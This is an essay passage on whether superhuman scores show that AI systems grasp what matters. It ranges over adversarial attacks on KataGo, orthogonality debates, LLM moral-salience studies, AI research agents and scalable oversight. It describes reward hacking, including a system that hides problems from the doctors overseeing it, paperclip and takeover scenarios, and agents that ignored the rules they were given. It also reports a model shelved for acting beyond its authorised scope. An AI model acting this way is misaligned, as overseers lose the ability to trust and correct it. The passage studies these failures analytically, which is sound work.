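By 2024, these defences had made attacks require more computing but had not stopped them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might still succeed. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Small changes in the shape of the ring, which made little difference to a human player, were enough to defeat programs that had learned to handle the earlier versions.

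The vision transformer's losses suggest that the usual network design was not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one. A program that trains only against copies of itself may seldom face an opponent that aims for positions with ring-shaped groups, and may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that fails on rings.

KataGo therefore failed for a different reason than the pneumonia models did. Its measure of success covered everything that matters to winning, but its usual opponents had not tested this part of the game.

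Comparing KataGo with people requires some caution. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with about 14% as much computing as KataGo's developers had used to train the program, and players had been using KataGo since 2019 without, as far as the researchers knew, exploiting the weakness. No human champion has had to play thousands of games against an opponent trained solely to beat them, with no chance to learn from the losses, and a champion might also show strange weaknesses under those conditions. The encircling groups are still a clear case of a consideration that amateurs grasp and that a program far stronger than the best humans had missed.

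### Moves that experts had missed

Experts can be the ones who overlook something. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly have considered playing at that stage. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

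If those commentators had been grading AlphaGo move by move, they might well have given one of its best moves a low grade. AlphaGo's overall record and the experts' later analysis make it reasonable to think that its choice reflected something the commentators had not taken into account.

Two games later, Lee played an unexpected move, the 78th, and AlphaGo made a serious error in reply. Its estimated chance of winning stayed at around 70% until some eight moves later, when it fell sharply. Lee won that game, his only win of the five.

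Move 37 does not show whether such a program has learned anything general that experts lack. Schut and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, using AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess. They looked for patterns in the activity of its neural network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four chess grandmasters then looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions illustrating the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

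This study is some of the best evidence that a system can know more than experts about what matters, since the grandmasters apparently learned something they could use in positions they had not seen. But it tested only four players. It also counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so it directly shows only that the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero more often. Given how strong AlphaZero is, they had probably learned something about chess too.

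These successes would be hard to explain if the programs were insensitive to what usually matters in Go and chess. A player that regularly neglected the safety of its groups in Go or its king in chess would lose most of its games. A superhuman win rate is therefore strong evidence that a program takes into account the considerations that come up constantly in play, even when people cannot say what they are.

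### What a task measure can test

A measure tests whether a system takes a consideration into account only if neglecting it lowers the score. The size of the drop is roughly

*drop in average score = how often the consideration changes the best option × the average score lost when the system neglects it.*

The loss is in the measure's units, so it can be zero even when the consideration matters greatly to the people affected. If either factor is close to zero, a system can neglect the consideration and still outperform humans.

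Games do well on the second factor, because anything that affects the result affects the score. How well they do on the first depends on the opponents. A program that has beaten many different opponents, including some trained to beat it, has passed a much harder test than one that has beaten copies of itself. Such a result can still become outdated quickly. One KataGo network won all 50 of its games against the original adversary while using only 32 visits per move. It then lost almost half its games to a retrained version of that adversary, even though it searched far more.

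Prediction accuracy is a weaker test of whether a system can advise, even if the test includes every kind of patient. A system can score well by finding whatever correlates with an outcome under existing practice, including the effects of decisions doctors have already made. A randomised trial that assigns some patients to each treatment shows what happens when doctors do something different. Such a trial of home treatment would have shown how dangerous it was for asthmatic patients, but it would have been hard to justify because doctors already considered it dangerous for them.

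For rare considerations, a few cases built around a single fact can be more informative than an average over a very large number of cases. Building them requires someone to think of the fact, or a search that can find it without being told what to look for, as Wang and colleagues' adversary did. That search was possible because Go has an undisputed winner, so a search for bad medical advice would need some other way to recognise bad advice.

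In the cancer example, hospitals could randomly assign patients to follow either the system's recommendation or their doctor's, and later ask them about side effects, time at home and anything else they had said they cared about. The results would be much better evidence of good advice than a record of accurate survival predictions. But they would still be very weak evidence of how the system handles a patient who lives three hours from the clinic and hopes to join a trial that opens in the spring.

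## The objection that intelligence includes knowing what matters

A common objection to premise 2 is that if intelligence includes knowing what matters, a system that truly surpassed people would know this too. For example, a system that predicts survival superbly but recommends intensive chemotherapy to someone who would hate every week of it doesn't seem very intelligent in the ordinary sense of the word.

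Philosophers and AI researchers have debated this objection mainly when asking whether a superintelligence, an AI far more able than people in almost every field, might destroy humanity while pursuing a trivial goal. The stakes are much lower in one patient's treatment, but it raises the same question of whether great ability can exist without good judgement about what to do with it.

### Weighing goals and reading intentions

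The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which he adapted for Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He was responding to stories such as one in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Pinker thinks these stories are self-refuting, because the AI has to be brilliant enough to gain enormous power but foolish enough to make elementary mistakes about what people meant. He wrote that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is "not an add-on to intelligence" but intelligence itself, as is the ability to understand what a speaker means in context. In an interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he called a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to all others "artificially stupid".

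The doctor's question about the two cancer treatments fits this view well. Any competent listener would understand her to be asking which treatment is best for this patient, taking into account how the patient wants to live. A system that chose a treatment by predicted survival alone would have misunderstood her.

But Pinker also wrote in the same article that goals are extraneous to intelligence. The two claims are compatible if intelligence means skill at balancing whatever goals a system has. A system whose only goal is to prolong survival has nothing to balance. It could be intelligent and still recommend the intensive course, because its goals don't include satisfying the patient's wish to be at home or doing what the doctor meant.

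Pinker also doubts that intelligence is a single general ability that systems have more or less of. He describes it as a collection of gadgets, each containing knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain, and he told Quillette (2018) that general AI is "probably an incoherent concept". If he is right, a system's having a superhuman gadget for predicting survival is little evidence that it has another for understanding patients. His account therefore supports premise 2 for narrow systems.

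Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, developed the charge of inconsistency in more detail. The title refers to an imagined AI, programmed to maximise human happiness, that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore asked how a system clever enough to outwit everyone who tried to stop it could believe that benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will. Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, had made a similar complaint about a story in which an AI learns to recognise smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He objected that the story's AI could control a galaxy but could not tell a smiley face from a human face.

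Loosemore blamed these stories on what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that an AI would be a logic engine that never doubts its conclusions. He argued that a real system would know that its more abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. If its programmers protested that they had never meant anything like a dopamine drip, it would have good evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong.

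Loosemore contrasted logic engines with "swarm relaxation" systems, in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints, so no single goal statement can easily override everything else the system knows. He counted about seven billion working swarm relaxation systems, all of them human, and no working general-purpose logic engines. He predicted that even a badly designed logic engine would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to be safe. Another version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says more cautiously that it would become "(probably) safer".

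Today's language models are neural networks, so they are closer to Loosemore's swarms than to his logic engines. They understand most everyday requests in context, which counts in his favour. His argument is weaker about goals than about beliefs. If the system had a view about what the programmers meant, their protest would show it that this view was wrong, but not that the drip was a poor way to maximise whatever the system was built to maximise.

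Loosemore suggested adding code that makes the system check its plans with the programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the smiley-face story, had pointed out that a system built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replied that a system told to check before acting should check before it rewires anyone. That is a fair answer if the system must always check before it acts, but not if its goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction.

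*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives an example of how such a safeguard can fail. An imaginary machine resets time until a chosen outcome occurs, and it has a Regret Button that makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam kills her before she can press it, so the machine has prevented the press without preventing the outcome she regretted. A medical system rewarded whenever doctors raised no objection could likewise earn its reward by showing them nothing to object to, even when something was wrong.

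### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon developed the objection into a dilemma for the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity, which they reconstruct as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence and includes the ability to reflect on goals. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a goal that someone else has supplied. The argument is valid only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout, and they doubt that either meaning makes both premises true.

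| Meaning of "intelligence" | Could it escape human control? | Can it go with any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Doubtful | Yes |
| General | Yes | Doubtful |

One objection is that instrumental intelligence works within a fixed frame. A chess program finds good moves, but it has no information about the rest of the world, not even what the pieces look like. Some writers imagine a chess computer that seizes the electricity supply, or kills everyone, to improve its play. Müller and Cannon point out that such a computer would have to consider the world beyond the board.

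They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier receives an order and looks for good ways to carry it out and stay alive, and his problem stays much the same throughout. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The survival system in the cancer example is like the soldier, because it can take side effects into account when they affect how long a patient lives, but its task doesn't include judging whether survival is what this patient most wants.

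The doubt about general intelligence is that people who have it reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing something similar.

Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program called "AlphaGo+++". Under the standard argument, this program can work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly cannot conclude that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a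 program that can see that a bank robbery is relevant to a board game would stop short of seeing that its own goals need reflection.

This is a good challenge to anyone who imagines a system with unlimited insight into means and none into ends. But the general in their example changes the problem only to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth fighting. A system could therefore be very good at redefining problems without questioning its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. The adult who lets the child win is a better example for their argument, but he presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began.

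Müller and Cannon consider two ways to defend the standard argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover, but then they should state and justify this assumption. Or they could say that a system might know which goals are right but have no motivation to pursue them. Müller and Cannon are unsure whether moral insight without motivation is possible.

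They criticize the argument about humanity's survival, but they accept that instrumental systems could do significant damage if people design or use them badly. A superhuman predictor of patient survival that doctors treat as an adviser would be a small example. The dilemma does not refute premise 2 for such systems.

### Whether reflection would change a system's goals

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied directly in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepted that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, though he thought it unclear how often it would do so. He argued that it would rarely change them.

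Suppose a system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It needs some criterion for deciding which goal is better, and the only one it has is its current goal. If *U* is the number of paperclips, it will switch only if

E[*U* | switch] > E[*U* | keep the current goal].

A system that cares about ecosystems will usually make fewer paperclips than one that cares about paperclips, so a system built to maximize paperclips keeps its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the system switches goals, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. Switching would then produce more paperclips, so the system would rewrite its goal.

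Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the lists of thoughts. A thought could be "accessible" to a system if the system can consider whether the thought is true or, in a stronger sense, only if the system can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider anything people can. But intelligence also means not believing falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, so a system's intelligence can make a thought inaccessible in the stronger sense.

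One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If utility means the number of Go games won, this is false, because holding everything else equal keeps that number the same. If the statement is about human suffering, the system could recognise that it is true and carry on, since it is not trying to reduce suffering.

In the doctor's case, "Being clear-headed at home matters to this patient" is a claim about the patient, so it is true or false whatever the system's goal is. Häggström could agree with Müller and Cannon that a sufficiently general system could find out whether it is true. They disagree about whether finding out would change what the system tries to do.

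Häggström's argument depends on the system having a stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a system that switched for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because recognising moral truths might lead any sufficiently intelligent agent to change its goal, whatever goal it started with.

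For that to happen, objective moral truths would have to exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out. Following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, he also considers a middle position in which reflection leads systems towards one of a limited number of stable goals, depending on where they start.

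Even if the Tall Order were true, the patient might not welcome the system's advice. A system moved by moral truth might decide that a scarce drug should go to someone else.

### Knowing and caring

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, introduced it by picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where a possible agent could occupy more or less any point. He allowed for some exceptions, such as a very unintelligent system that lacks the memory for complicated goals.

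Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but pointed out that the man could still plan his life with great skill. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate every fully rational being, a system that was not fully rational in this sense could still be extremely capable.

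Bostrom's definition of intelligence excludes what Pinker's includes, so neither definition can settle what an actual system will do. The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. That is enough to support premise 2, which is the same kind of claim, but the doctor can't use it to estimate how likely that possibility is with the system she is using.

According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. He drew partly on research into the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, systems with high general ability would tend to develop moral abilities as well, and it would be hard to remove these without damaging their other abilities.

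Dung replied that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about morality. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% accepted or leaned towards the opposite view.

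But internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. Dung imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist would say only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement.

Dung's reply may not fully answer Railton. Responding to an ethically relevant feature could mean acting on it as well as recognising it, so Railton's proposal may already include some of the motivation. Dung accepts that the question is partly empirical and offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Researchers can train systems to maximise almost any reward, including meaningless ones. Some video game systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so collects points. Dung leaves open whether a system trained on just any reward could learn to handle a wide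 range of complex real-world tasks, and how far his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways.

A language model first learns from human writing, which is full of what people want, fear and regret, so Railton's suggestion is plausible at least about knowledge. Dung's distinction applies to the later training, which influences what parts of that knowledge affect the model's answers.

A system that understands what people mean will follow an instruction to do what they mean only if it already aims to follow the intended meaning. Designers have to produce that aim through training, using their own incomplete understanding of what people value. A later, cleverer version of the system could explain exactly where the designers went wrong, but this would not give it a reason to change.

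### Restating the argument

The objection depends largely on the word "intelligence", but the argument from a good score starts from superhuman performance on a measure, not from intelligence. If Pinker is right that intelligence includes weighing what matters, then accurate survival predictions do not establish that the system is intelligent in his sense. Someone would first have to find out whether it weighs what matters, which is what the doctor wanted to know.

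The objection does give a good reason to expect more of broadly able systems. A system that performs well on thousands of kinds of request, many of them vague or involving conflicting aims, probably knows a great deal about what people care about. Without that knowledge it would fail many of those requests. A survival model or a Go program faces no such test. For a broad system, then, plain ignorance becomes a less likely explanation of a bad recommendation, and the system may instead have given a consideration no weight or left it unreported. Premise 2 can allow for this:

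*A system can lead on the measure while its output omits or goes against considerations that matter, even if the system knows about them.*

Suppose the system knows that intensive chemotherapy would rule the patient out of the drug trial in the spring. If its training has favoured short, confident answers, it may recommend the intensive course without mentioning the trial. The doctor would be no more able to notice the omission than if the system did not know about the trial.

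Understanding people well can even make training on approval less reliable. A system that reads people well is better at predicting when their estimates will be too high, which Arbital's condition rules out. The skill that Pinker regards as part of intelligence therefore also helps the system find answers that doctors will overrate.

On the other hand, if the doctor asks what else might change the decision, a system that knows about the trial can tell her about it, while a model that only predicts survival cannot. She would still have to decide whether the answer was honest and complete.

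## How well language models pick out what matters

A language model that gives advice has to notice which facts bear on the decision, give each one the right weight and reach a recommendation. A doctor who pastes in three pages of notes about her cancer patient leaves all three steps to the model. If she writes that the patient must choose between three more months of life and a clear head at home, she has already picked out what matters. Even an excellent answer would then be only weak evidence that the model could have found that conflict in the notes.

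In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) criticize most tests of moral reasoning in language models for using short scenarios from which someone has already removed most of the irrelevant detail. Many of these tests also score only the model's verdict, by comparing it with people's answers. Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues in which models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording a scenario without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict.

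### Moral features among irrelevant details

Kilov and colleagues gave six language models short moral vignettes. For each vignette, a model had to list the morally relevant features, assign them weights totalling 100, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement and say what further information would help. Lay people recruited online answered the same questions. A separate group of lay assessors then compared two answers at a time and chose the better one on each of the five points.

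The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published research and 590 assessors. For the second, the researchers took unpublished stories about everyday situations, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and asked an expert in moral philosophy to choose the best 12. These vignettes mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. The second experiment had 586 assessors, and professional philosophers also wrote answers.

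The researchers turned the assessors' choices into a score β for each source of answers. The probability that an assessor prefers source *i* to source *j* is

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The table shows the scores for identifying morally relevant features. The lay answers score 0, so a model that scores 0.33 wins about 58% of its comparisons with them, and one that scores −0.35 wins about 41%.

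| Source of answers | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | no significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |
| Philosophers | not included | no significant difference |

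Four models beat the lay answers on the published vignettes, but none did on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly better than the lay answers to clearly worse. DeepSeek's negative score is weaker evidence because the second experiment made 35 comparisons with the lay answers (seven sources on five points each), and one or two could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The scores for weighting on the new vignettes were −0.34 for Claude, −0.17 for Gemini and −0.12 for DeepSeek (not significant at the 5% level), almost the same as the scores for noticing. A model that misses an important feature has to divide its 100 points among the others, so poor noticing could cause poor weighting. The assessors may also have judged both noticing and weighting from one overall impression of each answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about weighting as a separate ability.

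No model did significantly worse than the lay answers at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, even on the new vignettes. Kilov and colleagues infer that the models reasoned well once they had the relevant features. Their design doesn't quite test this, because each model reasoned from its own list of features, which may have been incomplete. They acknowledge the problem and recommend giving every system the same inputs at each stage. A correct verdict also would not show that a model had noticed everything relevant.

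Four models beat the lay answers at identifying what further information was needed in the published vignettes. Gemini also did so in the new ones, although it was worse at picking out the relevant features already in the text. A model might therefore suggest a useful question to a doctor even if it had missed something in her notes.

The comparison favoured the lay people, because the researchers chose the best of several lay answers to each vignette but used the first answer each model gave. They did this in both experiments, so this alone can't explain the reversal. But the second experiment had different vignettes and new lay answers, and if those answers were better, every model's score would have fallen. GPT-4o was also tested on vignettes it had helped to rewrite.

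The assessors were lay people too, and someone who has not noticed a feature is unlikely to mark down an answer for omitting it. They may also have reacted to differences in style between human and machine writing. On average, the more popular answer in a comparison received about 73% of the votes, not far above the 64% or so expected if eight assessors tossed coins. The philosophers' failure to beat the lay answers could mean that expertise adds little in everyday dilemmas, or that the assessors could not recognise what it added.

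All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In the 2026 test by Li and colleagues, the best models came close to human raters at acting on facts that a question left unstated, which suggests that newer systems have partly overcome this weakness in everyday choices. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that models still fall short on SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of trick questions, while they reach the top of much more technical tests. Kirgis and colleagues connect this with a tendency to accept a request's premise without questioning it.

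Evidence on moral judgement in current models is less direct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the models' documented failures as evidence against attributing robust moral competence to them, even when their answers seem appropriate or persuasive. It also explains that such competence is hard to test because a good moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, some of which are not moral.

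### Judgement in research

A moral vignette takes a minute to read, but someone doing research has to judge what matters repeatedly over weeks. They have to choose a hypothesis, decide which data would test it, and work out whether to fix the approach or start over after a disappointing result.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps unaided, on two research questions from papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it normally receives. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus separate computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the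 results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but at least this older weakness had largely disappeared. The researchers also found the agents' early hypotheses sensible and similar to their own first ideas.

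But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped after five hours when the first showed some positive results. The agent working on tables tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one of the original paper's authors called "a huge leap".

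Each agent could also send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Its reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the personality traits in one study were hand-picked. The reviews included the flaws that the experts considered most damaging, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An agent that counts one fatal flaw and nine small ones equally will rate the paper as 90% repaired after fixing the small ones. In practice, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same data and methods.

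The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, so its verdicts broadly agreed with the experts'. Kirgis and colleagues think there may be a gap between judging research and producing it, and that developers might use this gap to train better researchers. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

The agents also acknowledged rules about how long to explore and then ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. A more serious case came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved a capable model because of what the commentator Zvi, in *AI #188*, described as alignment failures. These reportedly included a failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope.

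Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding system to check whether the software around the model had caused the earlier failure. This agent found real data for the problem, a clear improvement. But it then used most of its budget switching between hypotheses, had little left to test the one it chose, and again made no novel contribution.

Two research questions are too few to say how often agents would fail at such work. The graders were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that the papers came from AI, and had already answered the questions their own way. The team that led the evaluation is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team disclosed this and published the reviews so that others could judge them. Its members disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the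 agents reasoned badly or stuck to their early conclusions. If either of the last two explanations is right, the agents might have known what good research looks like but failed to use that knowledge when their first plans went wrong.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division between doing research and directing it. The company says its agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

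The agents might still choose well. A plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and a company may keep such decisions with people for reasons of safety or habit. But the agents' growing success on assigned tasks is weak evidence that they would be good at choosing them. OpenAI could test this by having agents and researchers each propose experiments, running a random selection from both lists and comparing how useful the results are.

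### Important results in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest recent evidence that AI can do important research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

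One paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros still in question have a real part of exactly 1/2. The paper claims to show that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier results had excluded only a narrowing region. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

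Other mathematicians gave their first reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Xiaolei Wu looked at the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in his field there. He added that some people still said the problems solved in their own fields were not so important. They may be right about particular problems, but anyone who rates a problem as less important only after a machine has solved it is a poor judge of what the machine has achieved.

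If the proofs hold up, the model can solve problems that mathematicians consider important. The proofs don't show whether it can pick such problems, because its users gave it a list of about 4,000. Henry Wilton wrote that mathematicians have given open problems their value, over decades or even centuries. OpenAI relied on the same judgement when it introduced an earlier batch in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, saying that all ten problems were of substantial interest to their mathematical communities. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be.

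AI systems have ranked open problems in mathematics by importance, and Leech and colleagues report that 90 of the apparent proofs are for problems in the resulting "top 500". Ranking problems tests a system's judgement of importance more directly than proving them does, but a system could do well by summarising the opinions of mathematicians, who have written a great deal about which problems they prize. Ranking questions that nobody has yet discussed would be a harder test.

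Solving the problems did require one kind of judgement about relevance. Roman Sauer described his technique for replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He and others had used it in two papers, and OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he said could hardly be further apart. Choosing the right technique from all of mathematics is a difficult version of the frame problem, and no programmer had listed the options in advance. This is strong evidence that the model can tell what is relevant to a fixed goal, which is the first of the three senses of "matters".

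Importance in the wider senses depends on who is judging it. In late October, OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the question matters little to many physicists, because the theory's predictions already match the data, but matters a great deal to mathematicians. A model choosing between this problem and another would need to know whose interests it was serving.

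Mathematicians also complain that the papers don't show which steps are important. In September, OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Javier Gómez-Serrano said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper did not show which parts were important, which were routine or how the ideas might be used elsewhere. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a similar reaction to a proof that began where his own work had stopped. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still would not know why the approach was sensible to try.

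The model may be able to answer such questions even though the answers aren't in its papers. Lean accepts a valid proof even if nobody has marked the steps that matter, so training a model only to satisfy the checker gives it no incentive to mark them. Yuen could ask the model why it tried this approach and whether the same idea solves other problems. If the model named a problem that nobody had connected with his work, and the idea solved it, he would have good reason to think the model understood what was important in its proof.

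## Why a judgement of importance can be hard to check

At least part of a mathematician's work is easier to check than to do, because a computer can confirm a Lean proof even if nobody understands why the approach was worth trying. But according to Premise 4, checking a judgement of what matters often takes ability that the evaluator lacks. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives the usual reason. A person overseeing a smarter system cannot reliably find out the right answer, since the work may be too complex to follow and its flaws too subtle to catch.

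### The case that checking is easier

A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, but recovering them from their product is practically impossible. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that the security of the internet depends on this.

Computer scientists describe such cases with the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For example, if the problem is whether a number has a factor between 2 and some limit, the proof is such a factor, which a single division confirms. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case some answers are quick to check but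 not quick to find.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many other fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Separate review committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would already agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that the reviewers were right.

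In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example of a model that writes a program too long for anyone to review reliably. A second model acts as a critic, pointing to one line and giving an input on which the program will fail, so the reviewer has only that line to check. Similarly, the doctor could make a phone call to confirm a critic's warning that intensive chemotherapy would rule her patient out of a trial in the spring. But Leike granted that a reviewer who confirms every bug the critic reports "might not find all the problems".

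Leike also listed exceptions to his principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure the ingredients without a laboratory, and the market is often full of poor products. Leike left open how much easier evaluation is when the evaluator can't try something out, such as code that may be too dangerous to run. The doctor similarly can't give the same patient both treatments and compare the results.

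*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about as hard, and much harder. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but testing it takes years. According to the essay, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is roughly right, systems will tend to become superhuman first at tasks whose results people can check, and their success at those tasks will be weak evidence about the quality of their judgements that people cannot check.

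### Wentworth and Christiano

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI researcher John Wentworth disputed the general principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one. He accepted that it holds for problems in NP, but NP by definition includes only problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

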